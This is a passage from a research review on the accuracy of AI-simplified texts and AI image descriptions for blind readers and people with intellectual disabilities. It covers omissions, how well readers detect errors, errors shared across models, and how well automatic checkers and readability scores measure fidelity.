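Asking for simple language can also make a model leave out other meanings of a word. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh, 2025) tested how five language models defined English words with more than one meaning, such as "bat". An answer counted as complete if it gave all the meanings, mentioned that there were others, or asked for the context.

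| Request | Complete answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary definition | 69–84% |
| Definition "in simple language" | 22–44% |
| "Explain like I am 5 years old" | 1–16% |

GPT-4o mini gave several meanings when asked for an ordinary definition of "bat", including the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but mentioned only the animal when asked for a simple definition. Nothing in the simple definition is false, but it will confuse someone who has just read about a cricket bat.

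The models were given the words without context. A model that simplifies a whole letter can often use the context to pick the right meaning, so the risk is greater when someone looks up a single word from a letter. For example, a benefits office may call its decision to pay someone an "award", but a simple definition might mention only prizes. Reminding the models that some words have more than one meaning helped a lot, raising the share of complete simple definitions by 39 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick. The models could evidently give the other meanings, but left them out when asked to be simple.

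### Whether omissions have fallen as much as fabrications

Newer models rarely produce gibberish. One older system that Devaraj and colleagues tested produced it in about 27% of its simplified news sentences, while experts at TREC 2023 judged 98% of the outputs they rated to be perfectly fluent.

Newer models also seem to make fewer claims that the source doesn't support. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had several models write plain-language summaries of medical research. The source didn't support 4.8% of the claims in GPT-4o's summaries, compared with 2.4% for the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also judged whether the claims were supported and might have favoured its own summaries, although the researchers checked its judgments of support against those of three medical annotators.

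The explanations that the models added did not improve in the same way. The judge compared them with five extracts from the medical literature and could verify 67.1% of GPT-4o's explanations and 64.2% of GPT-5.2's. An unverified explanation may still be true, because five extracts can't cover everything. But reviewers can't check these explanations against the source text, so it is worrying that the extracts didn't support about a third of them either.

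Giving GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader increased the share of readers' questions that its summaries covered from 42.5% to 56.4%, but reduced the share of verified explanations to 50.9%. Personalized summaries may therefore be more useful but also need more checking.

There is much less evidence that omissions have fallen. At TREC 2024, the two entries built on GPT-3.5 scored 90.0 and 87.0 for completeness, while the two built on the newer, full-size GPT-4o scored 86.8 and 81.2. The teams used different instructions and training, so these scores don't prove that the newer model was worse, but they don't show an improvement either. Chan and colleagues didn't count omissions from the source, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.2 leaves out less.

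Some omissions are trivial. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, tested summaries from their company's cancer-care app. Despite the title, the summaries are for clinicians. An AI judge gave them an average of 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness and 0.86 for completeness. When the researchers read the summaries that scored low on completeness, they found the main reason for the low scores was that the patient's name didn't appear after the first sentence.

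The evidence suggests that fabrications have become rarer, but it does not suggest that harmful omissions have fallen as much. To find out, researchers would have to give old and new models the same texts and count only the missing facts that a reader needed. They would also need to include official letters, because the studies here mostly used news, science and medical texts. A benefits letter can contain several deadlines, conditions and exceptions on one page, so the error rate in simplifying one could be quite different.

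## What readers can detect without access to the source

Blind people catch some of the errors in AI descriptions by comparing the descriptions with what they can touch, hear, remember or ask someone about. In one experiment they caught about half of the errors, and when they missed one, they were usually confident that the description was right. Readers of simplified texts have fewer ways to check, and there is hardly any research on whether they notice errors.

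### How blind people check a description

The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on what they already knew. One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Others were so used to text-reading apps that they automatically corrected common mistakes, such as "Heetos" for Cheetos or a web address ending in "dot corn". Context helps less when the wrong reading also makes sense. One app read a deadline of 10/01 on a work document as October 1st, when the correct date was January 10th.

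Readers can settle some questions by touch or sound. One interviewee could often tell tinned beans from tinned corn by shaking the tins. When an app suggested that a packet contained ice pops or ice cream bars, another interviewee could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping.

Interviewees asked sighted people about important matters, or in passing when someone happened to be there. One who worked in schools doubted an app's description of a vending machine in the staff room, because no staff room they knew had one. A colleague confirmed it was there. Background knowledge can therefore make people doubt a correct description as well as a wrong one.

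Many also tried a second app or device, which didn't always help. When one app described a clock in a room and another described a hat, the user couldn't tell which to believe. Questioning the same app can be even less useful. Be My AI called one user's white cane a hiking pole, and kept doing so after the user asked whether it was a white cane. Another interviewee, who had used the app to read the extension number of their work phone, found a much better check. They rang the number and reached the school counsellor, which showed that the number was wrong.

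Another common check is to take the photo again. Some of the 12 blind and low-vision people Hong and Kacorri interviewed for *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) did this when they doubted a result. If glare hid the dose on a medicine box the first time, a photo from another angle may show it. If the descriptions of the two photos give different doses, at least one is wrong.

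People often don't check at all. The 12 interviewees described 20 cases of a person regularly using a particular app, and in nine the person never verified the results. Some trusted the app, while others thought they would notice any error without checking. This fits the survey by Garg and colleagues, in which many people said they would rely on AI alone to read a medication label.

The main limit on these checks is that people ask an app about things they don't know. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people, who found checking easiest when they already had background knowledge. Many preferred to ask a person about money, medicine or navigation. This is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which questions are risky. Someone who asks an app to find the offers in a supermarket leaflet may not expect the leaflet to contain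 a safety recall.

### A test with fifteen groceries

Hong and Kacorri also measured how many errors people could catch. They sent 15 grocery products to each participant's home, 12 participants in all, along with a phone app that named the product in a photo or answered "Don't know". Some products, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, were hard to tell apart by touch. Participants photographed each product, heard the app's answer, judged whether it was right, and said how certain they were. Then they went through all 15 again.

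The app named the product correctly 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, although this varied a lot from person to person. They seldom rejected a correct answer, doing so less than once each in 30 trials. Based on the study's averages, about 86% of the answers they accepted were correct, compared with 76% of all answers.

Their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. They were certain or very certain 90% of the time when they accepted a correct answer and 84% of the time when they accepted a wrong one.

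Practice didn't seem to help either. Participants caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance, and they decided faster the second time. Yet eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. People remember the errors they caught but don't know about the ones they missed, so unless someone tells them, they could go on for years thinking they catch nearly everything.

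Participants noticed some errors only because they had similar products to compare. One realised the app had made a mistake when it identified two different cans of flavoured water as apricot.

The 49% figure doesn't apply directly to current apps because the test used an older type of image recogniser that gave only a short label. A modern description contains more claims that could be wrong, but also more details that might sound odd to the listener. The test was easier than daily life in one respect, because participants knew to look for errors and had heard a list of the 15 products. Four of the 12 participants were also legally blind with some vision beyond light perception, while the others had only light perception or none.

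### Objects in the hand and images on the web

Several of these checks work only when the person has the object, which rules them out for most images on the web.

| Check | Product in the hand | Photo on a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, weight, sound or smell | Can reveal the wrong kind of product, but rarely a wrong flavour or dose | Impossible |
| A new photo | Can avoid glare or bring missing text into view | Impossible |
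| Memory | Useful for things the person bought or owns | Useful only if they know the subject |
| Surrounding information | Usually little | A caption or article may support or contradict the description |
| A second app | Possible | Possible if the reader can save or share the image |
| A sighted person | Possible, if someone is available and the matter isn't private | The same |

Suppose a news site publishes a photo of a flooded street, and the reader's phone describes six people on a roof. The article can confirm the flood but may not mention the roof. The reader can't check the description by handling what the photo shows or by retaking it from another angle. The reader can send the photo to another app, but if it is dark or blurred, the second app will have to work from the same poor image.

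Agreement between an AI's image description and the caption is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems if the AI read the caption first, because the AI may have repeated it.

Some systems point to the evidence for their answers, which should in principle make checking easier. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about science documents and identifies the parts it used, but cautions that opening a data file or going back to the original PDF may not be practical for a blind reader. References can also be wrong. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who used AI for help with computer problems opened links, compared sources and retraced their steps before concluding that some references were inaccurate or made up. A sighted person would have to do this too, but it takes longer with a screen reader.

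### One description or nine

Running an image through several apps is slow, and a listener has to remember each answer while hearing the next. For their 2025 paper *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a tool that automates the comparison. It sent each image to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Another model then split the nine descriptions into single facts, grouped the facts about the same thing, and merged them into one text.

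Where the descriptions differed, the merged text gave every version and could show which models supported each one. In one example, a coffee table's top was described as marble (all three GPT answers and two from Gemini), glass (all three from Claude) or wood (one from Gemini). The tool also wrote a shorter summary that listed the models' agreements, their disagreements, and the details only some of them mentioned.

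Fifteen people who already used AI descriptions tested the tool. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. The researchers chose nine images they expected to cause trouble. Three were difficult for models to interpret, such as a map full of numbers and the dial of a washing machine. Three were poor photos, including one of medication, and three raised questions of taste, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched.

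Each participant got a single description for three of the images, the full list of nine descriptions for another three, and the merged text with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list, and 2.62 with the merged text and summary (4.9 times as many as with one description). These averages include mistaken flags and matters of opinion. The researchers also compared the flagged claims with the images, which makes it possible to count only the correct flags. Each column below covers 45 attempts (15 people with three images each).

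| Flagged claims | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative, correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| **All correct flags** | **18** | **69** | **91** |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |

The stricter count gives about the same increase in correct flags, from 18 with one description to 91 with the merged text. False alarms also rose, but by less. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 18 of 23 flags were correct with one description, compared with 91 of 104 with the merged text. The merged text also produced more correct flags and fewer false alarms than the plain list, perhaps because participants didn't have to find the differences themselves.

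Some of this increase must come from extra errors in the additional descriptions, so it doesn't mean that people caught five times the share of errors. The study doesn't report how many errors there were to find, and nine descriptions will usually contain more errors than one. For example, if a table is marble in GPT's description and glass in Claude's, at least one description is wrong, but someone who hears only a correct GPT description has no error to flag.

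The results for a single description are still worrying. Participants correctly flagged a false claim in only seven of 45 attempts, although they knew they were looking for unreliable claims and the images were difficult.

Participants also had little evidence to judge by. More than half of their 24 flags for single descriptions were about missing detail, and another five were about tentative wording. One participant thought a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics was very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, they mainly looked for inconsistencies, which accounted for 112 of the 118 flags with the merged text.

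Seeing the variations also lowered trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the reliability of a single description at 5.78 and the merged text at 3.93. Lower trust is probably an improvement for these images, but the study didn't include easy ones. Nine descriptions of a coffee mug will also differ in some details, and the tool could make people doubt a description that was right. Researchers would need to test it on images that models describe well to show that it helps people trust the right descriptions.

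Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Thirteen found the plain list too much to process. But an AI also writes the summary, so readers have to trust it to report the nine descriptions correctly.

### Why agreement between models is not proof

Comparing descriptions from different models reveals an error only if the descriptions differ. If all the models make the same mistake, the summary lists it as an agreement. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues felt "pretty secure" about the agreements, which is natural but can be a mistake.

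If three models each misread 10% of medicine labels and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about the same label once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A reader who accepted only unanimous answers would be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

If half of each model's errors came from labels that mislead all three in the same way, the models would give the same wrong answer for 5% of labels. For example, they might all fill in a painkiller's usual strength when glare hides the number. The models would agree on about 86% of labels, so about 6% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. Asking three models would then reduce the reader's risk from 10% to about 6%, rather than to 0.1%.

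Models do share errors like this. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to count the stripes or legs. The models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time on average, and 75.7% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, such as three stripes or four legs.

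Newer models may well do better with five-legged dogs, but a similar problem can arise with an unusual product, such as a familiar brand of painkiller in a new strength. Models that have learned the usual strength may all report it. If they do, a blind reader who compares their descriptions will hear no disagreement.

A majority vote can fail on ordinary products too. In the test by Garg and colleagues, it would have misidentified the box of Sprite Zero as Pepsi.

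Tests with written questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one was right.

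Using better models doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models tended to give the same wrong answer more often. Using models from different companies doesn't fully prevent shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some of their confident errors on difficult science questions. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers. Models that write freely can be wrong in more ways, so they probably share a smaller proportion of their errors, but they may still share some.

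Two apps may use the same model. When Chen and colleagues did their study, Be My AI ran on GPT-4o, which was also available in ChatGPT, so someone who checked one against the other could have been asking the same model twice.

Disagreement between apps is more informative than agreement. If two apps give different doses, the reader knows there is a problem. A matching dose is more likely to be right, but someone who could be harmed by a mistake still has a good reason to ask a pharmacist.

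### Details that the reader doesn't know to ask about

Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, even with nine descriptions to compare. In the earlier example of the woman with a stomach ulcer, all nine might leave out the warning on the painkiller box, so no disagreement between them would alert her.

If only one description included the warning, the summary would show it as a unique mention. But participants in the study by Chen and colleagues were often suspicious of details that only one or two descriptions mentioned. One wanted to know about the axes of a graph but wasn't sure whether to believe the only description that included them. Another flagged Romania on a map because only some of the models mentioned it, although it was correct. A lone mention can be a fabrication, but it can also be an important detail that the other descriptions missed. For a medicine warning, it makes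 more sense to treat a lone mention as a reason to check than as a probable error.

Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Being Accurate*, studied what people miss when a description contains no false claims. Researchers playing an AI described 3D models to ten blind and low-vision people, using scripts already checked for accuracy. Participants could ask questions while copying a model in clay, and then had to suggest a change to it.

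Six of the ten became unsure what to change because they realised they didn't know whether the model already had features that would conflict with their idea. One suggested adding claws to a dragon without knowing whether it had any. Another realised they had heard nothing about whether a model of a public building had writing on it. Both could have asked earlier but had no reason to until they had to make a change.

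Changing a 3D model takes more detailed knowledge than most everyday tasks, so people won't run into gaps this often when they ask about their shopping. But the same thing can happen with a medicine box. The woman with an ulcer might know to ask about ulcers, but someone who has never heard that a medicine can affect driving probably won't ask whether the box mentions it.

Readers may still miss errors when they have access to all the text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read an AI's step-by-step explanations of its reasoning, some of which contained errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, and people who missed an error trusted the model about as much as if there had been none. Readers also have to notice something absent when a letter leaves out an exception, though that isn't the same as a missing step in an argument.

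### What comprehension tests measure

Researchers have mostly studied whether people with intellectual disabilities understand a simplified text, not whether they can detect errors in it. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) compared how 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without them read German texts on a tablet. Each text came in three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts, and a simplification by an AI model. Every participant read 12 texts, each in only one version.

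After each text, participants rated how difficult it was on a five-point scale that used colours and faces as well as words. They then answered four multiple-choice questions with the text still in front of them. Across all versions, participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly and the others 92.8%. Guessing would have given about 25%.

The difficulty ratings were the least reliable measure for the participants with intellectual disabilities. The experts' simplifications should have been easier than the originals, but this group's ratings hardly reflected that. Their answers to the questions showed a clearer, though still small, difference. They also tended to rate the AI's versions as slightly easier than the originals, but their answers showed only a modest benefit, so a text can apparently feel easier to readers without their understanding it much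 better.

Säuberli and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ratings worked badly. Participants differed a lot in reading ability, and some seemed to lose interest and stop reading. A few had recorded reading speeds of thousands of words per minute, so they had skipped the text or only glanced at it. If someone skips a text and rates it "very easy", the rating is poor evidence of how easy the text is, but their score on the questions will at least tend towards what guessing would produce.

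The AI model in this study is outdated, and current models would almost certainly simplify texts better. The problem with ratings has more to do with the readers, so newer models are less likely to fix it. An organization that asks people with intellectual disabilities only whether a text was easy may get a misleading answer, even about whether they understood it.

Comprehension questions don't test fidelity either. In this study, the researchers wrote the questions using the original texts and the experts' versions, but where the AI had changed some information, they changed the answer key to match. They also removed nine of the 48 questions from the results for the AI's texts because the AI had left out the information needed to answer them.

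This was reasonable, since the researchers wanted to know whether people understood the text in front of them. But it means that a participant could get full marks for understanding a false statement. If the AI had changed a deadline from 14 March to 14 May, "14 May" would have counted as correct. The results also exclude the questions that had revealed omissions.

### Whether readers notice errors in simplified texts

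No study seems to have directly tested whether people with intellectual disabilities notice errors in simplified texts. The synonym experiment that Moreno and Martínez describe comes fairly close, but it tested single words, not whether a whole text was faithful to its original.

Säuberli and colleagues offer only an indirect clue. Participants without intellectual disabilities read the AI's versions more slowly than the others and rated them as no easier than the originals. The researchers think this group may have been more sensitive to errors in grammar and meaning. But slow reading doesn't show that someone has noticed an error, and noticing clumsy grammar is different from noticing a wrong deadline.

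A direct test could put deliberate errors into simplified letters and ask people to point out anything that seemed wrong. The type of error would matter a great deal:

- A letter that gives the deadline as 14 March in one sentence and 14 May in another contradicts itself, so a careful reader could notice.
- A letter that mentions the reader's three children when they have two conflicts with something they know.
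- A letter that consistently says 14 May instead of 14 March gives no sign of the error.
- A letter that leaves out the exception for people in hospital gives no sign of it either.

Even a professor of law couldn't find the last two errors from the simplified letter alone, unless they already knew the rules. The test would therefore need a group without intellectual disabilities, to separate errors that nobody can detect from errors that are harder for some readers to detect. It would also need some correct letters, because a person who doubts every sentence will catch all the errors but still be unable to use the letter.

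Comparing several AI versions might reveal some omissions. If one version of the benefits letter mentions people in hospital and two don't, the difference is worth checking. But this approach, which helped blind participants, could be much harder for these readers. In a memory test by Säuberli and colleagues, participants with intellectual disabilities could typically repeat a sequence of at most four or five digits, while the others could repeat seven. Even among the blind participants, who all used AI descriptions regularly, most found a list of nine descriptions too much to keep track of.

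A comparison tool for people with intellectual disabilities would probably have to find the difference itself and give them one short message, such as "There may be a different date for people in hospital. Ask the benefits office." They could act on that without reading three letters if they understood the message and could reach the office.

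## What automatic checks catch and miss

Software can compare an AI's output with its source in seconds, whereas the intended reader usually doesn't have access to both. How many errors the software catches depends greatly on whether it checks for missing facts as well as false claims.

### A check in two directions

The usual check splits the output into single claims and tests each one against the source. *VisExMEM* (2026), a method for scoring image descriptions, has a model do this and mark the part of the picture that bears on each claim. If a description mentions three dogs and the picture shows two, the claim about the number gets a low score, even if the rest of the description fits.

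This is a forward check of the simplified benefits letter, which leaves out the extra time for people in hospital:

| Claim in the simplified letter | Original letter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The office is checking your housing benefit | "We are reviewing your entitlement" | Supported |
| Housing benefit helps you pay your rent | Nothing about this | Unsupported |
| Fill in the form that came with the letter | "Complete the enclosed form" | Supported |
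| Send it back by 14 March | The same date | Supported |
| If it is late, the office may pause your payments | "we may suspend your payments" | Supported |

The only claim that fails the check is the explanation of housing benefit, which is true and useful. Once someone confirms it, the letter passes. A very strict checker might flag 14 March because it isn't everyone's deadline, but software that matches each claim with the closest sentence in the original will find the same date there and accept the claim.

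A reverse check lists the facts in the source, selects the ones the reader needs, and searches for them in the output.

| Fact in the original letter | Does the reader need it? | In the simplified letter? |
|---|---|---|
| The office is reviewing your housing benefit | Yes | Yes |
| The review is under regulation 12 | No | No |
| The form is due by 14 March | Yes | Yes |
| The office may suspend payments if the form is late | Yes | Yes |
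| People in hospital have until 28 days after they leave | Yes, if they are in hospital | **No** |

This check finds the missing exception, but it also finds that "regulation 12" is missing. Without the middle column, the software would report every useful cut as an error. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that finds terms and other words missing from a simplified medical text and puts them back, on the assumption that a text closer to the original is more complete. In the benefits letter, such a system could restore "regulation 12" as readily as "hospital".

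Omissions are harder to detect in image descriptions than in simplified texts, because a picture doesn't come with a list of facts. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions of the same picture from five models. When one description included a detail that another lacked or contradicted, a judge model checked the picture to decide which was right. This method misses any fact that all five descriptions leave out.

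### How software tests a claim

One method uses an entailment model, which takes a passage and a claim and estimates how likely it is that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) uses such a model to compare every sentence of the original with the simplified text, once for contradictions and once for coverage. The two scores need to be separate because a simplification can omit a sentence without contradicting it.

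Another method uses software to write a question from the original letter, such as "How long does someone in hospital have to return the form?", and then try to answer it from the simplified letter alone. If it can't, the fact is probably missing. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) tests picture descriptions in a similar way, by checking which questions a model can answer from the description without seeing the picture. For one picture, the model could answer the same 20 of 23 questions from each of three systems' descriptions, but the descriptions differed greatly in length and accuracy. A good coverage score is therefore little evidence that a description is free of false claims.

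Questions can also help check explanations that aren't in the original. In the medical summaries behind *PlainQAFact* (2025), 44% of the sentences were explanations the writers had added. The system detects these and checks them against outside medical sources. It judged them clearly better than a language model simply instructed to do so.

That simpler approach, a model judge, is popular because it needs only a written instruction. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google that checks for both missing and added claims. A Gemini model splits the original into claims, matches each with a passage in the simplification, and lists any claims in the simplification that have no match. It then gives penalty points, such as 4 for adding something false, 2 for leaving out a whole claim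 and 1 for a minor distortion.

The researchers used these points to choose the best instructions for the model that writes the simplifications. They divided the points by ten and subtracted the result from a readability score between 1 and 10. One extra point of readability therefore makes up for five missing claims per text, whatever those claims are. Leaving out the hospital exception would lower the score by 0.2. This trade-off may be sensible for someone browsing a science article, but a benefits office would presumably want a letter to fail if it left out even one exception.

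The system still seems to have kept much of the meaning. In a randomized study of 4,563 adults, readers of its simplifications answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplifications.

For pictures that contain print, software can also read the text with a separate text-recognition program and compare the result with the description character by character. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to penalize wrongly copied text. On the painkiller box, a second reading could return "400 mg" where the description has "200 mg". It could also help with the reverse check, because the recognised text provides a list of facts, including the ulcer warning. But glare or blur that caused the first model to make a mistake may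 also cause errors in the second reading.

### How well these checks agree with people

*DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts' scores for 360 simplifications of German news sentences with the average scores from three small model judges. On whether the simplification kept the meaning, the correlation was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. That is fairly good, but the judges gave overall scores of 40 to 100 to a group of simplifications that the experts scored below 20. Under the scoring rules, a text could only score that low if it failed badly on meaning, simplicity or fluency.

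The judges also had trouble telling these qualities apart. Their scores for simplicity and meaning were strongly correlated (0.82), while the experts' scores were only weakly correlated (0.25). The judges may therefore overrate the accuracy of a text that reads easily, which is a serious fault in a checker for Easy Read. These judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better.

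A judge can also be too strict about cuts. In *German4All* (2025), a judge's verdicts on added information agreed to a significant extent with people's labels for fabrication, but it seemed harsher about lost information in the easiest versions, where a good writer cuts the most.

Results vary a lot between checkers. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested checks on short AI-written hotel summaries. An older entailment model's scores correlated at 0.08 with human judgments of errors, which is close to useless, while a newer one trained on more data reached 0.67. Among the language models used as judges, GPT-4o reported far too many errors and o3-mini far too few.

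Lu and colleagues had people review the problems that their judge model found in descriptions of 500 pictures by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models. After an automatic filter removed obvious mistakes, the reviewers confirmed 33,136 of the 55,728 proposed omissions (59%) and 3,101 of the 7,099 proposed false claims (44%). Many of the omissions were presumably trivial, since the judge was set up to flag any missing detail and the same detail could come up in several comparisons. Even so, an organization that used this judge to correct descriptions automatically would often change something that was already right.

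These figures cover only the problems the judge reported. Lu and colleagues point out that a judge doesn't penalize errors it can't detect.

### Learning which omissions matter

The best recent evidence on finding omissions comes from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-written summaries of hospital stays. These summaries are for doctors, so the results don't show how well the method would work for Easy Read, but the problem of deciding what matters is the same.

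The researchers used clinicians' past decisions to determine what is important, rather than asking a model. They took the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, about 2.9 million sentences, and the summaries clinicians had written. A language model labelled which note sentences were reflected in each summary, and a second model learned to predict this for new patients. To check an AI summary, the system picks the 100 sentences from the notes that a clinician would be most likely to use, and a language model looks for each one in the summary. Any it doesn't find are possible omissions.

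The researchers compared this with a pipeline that used a model judge, GPT-5-mini, to determine what was important. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from each system for 25 hospital stays, without knowing which system had produced them.

| Result | OmitEHR | Model-judge pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
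| Candidates confirmed by both | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Stays with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR was also cheaper, at 3 to 13 cents per summary. The gap between the top two rows shows how often the clinicians disagreed about what counted as an important omission. The study included no decoys, such as facts the summary did contain, so the clinicians may have been too ready to confirm what they were shown.

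A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many omissions the system missed. To find out, clinicians would have had to read each patient's full notes, about 580 sentences. The system may well have missed quite a few, because the 100 sentences it picked included only about half of the sentences labelled as important.

An organization with a large archive of documents and good Easy Read versions of them could try the same approach. But the software would learn whatever the past writers usually did. If they tended to drop exceptions that affect few people, it would treat the hospital exception as unimportant.

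### Scores that don't measure fidelity

Some widely used scores involve no check of the facts at all. The Flesch Reading Ease formula, for example, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and a higher score means an easier text. The simplified benefits letter scores about 92. If the AI had changed "14 March" to "14 May", the score would be identical, because both months have one syllable. Adding the hospital exception back in its original words would lower the score to about 86, so anyone who went by the formula would prefer the letter without it.

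*Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) compared over a thousand readability measures with people's ratings of simplified texts. The strongest correlations with ratings of meaning were only about 0.43, and for individual sentences they came mostly from changes in the number and variety of words. A text that has lost many words has often lost some meaning too, but a word count can't show which facts are missing.

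The word-overlap score BLEU counts the words and phrases a simplification shares with a version written by a person. SARI, another overlap score, also compares the simplification with the original to see which words it kept, added or deleted. Changing the month in the benefits letter would alter one of its 43 words, so the overlap would hardly change, but a correct simplification in different words could score badly. Korobeynikova and colleagues found that both scores matched their experts' ratings poorly.

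Overlap can work better when a good output reuses the source's words. In the hotel study, simple word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments, nearly as high as the best entailment model's. But Schmidtová and colleagues warn that it easily misses negation, since "pets are allowed" and "pets are not allowed" share almost all their words. A score that compared the general meaning of the texts had a correlation of only 0.12, because it stayed high whenever the summary was on the right topic.

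Developers who aim for these scores can raise their total without making the text more faithful. *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles* (Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) describes an entry in a Spanish competition that used a readability formula and two similarity scores. The system rewrote each text up to five times and kept a new version if the average of readability and similarity went up. In one Easy Read test, readability rose from 64.3 to 74.3 and both measures of similarity to the human version fell, but the average still improved. The entry came second for Easy Read and first for plain language.

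The equivalent for pictures is an image-text similarity score such as CLIPScore. A model converts the picture and the description into lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists match. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues found in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) that the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when they paired descriptions with the wrong pictures. The score can therefore catch a description of an entirely different picture.

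CLIPScore did not help in judging which descriptions were useful. Sixteen blind and low-vision people rated descriptions of pictures in Wikipedia articles, and their overall ratings had a correlation of 0.075 with CLIPScore. One reason is that the score ignores the article. If a description of a picture mentions only the gazebo, it gets the same score in an article about gazebos as in one about sculpture, where the reader needs to know about the statue in the foreground. The test measured usefulness, so it doesn't show how often CLIPScore misses false details, but a score for the whole picture is a poor way to find one wrong digit in a description of a medicine label.

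### When the checker makes the same mistake

In the Google system, Gemini models both wrote and checked the simplifications. If a model misreads a sentence when simplifying it, a related model may misread it in the same way when checking. Using a model from another developer as the checker helps less than one might expect.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the reason in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two models accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

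p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims. The table shows how much different second models would help.

| Second model | Accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

The two correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models within and across families, measured on 15 open models. Changing family reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a slightly different way of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, changing family raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged a fixed set of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more closely related when one model checks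 another's writing.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave entailment questions to nine models from seven families and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. On one set of questions, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Some of these errors may be debatable, because the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed.

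*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) likewise found that ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A checker from another developer is still worth trying, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer share more errors. But it makes more sense to choose a checker for its accuracy on a small set of outputs whose errors people have already marked, as Hossain and colleagues suggest for judges in general. For simplifications, that set should include omissions.

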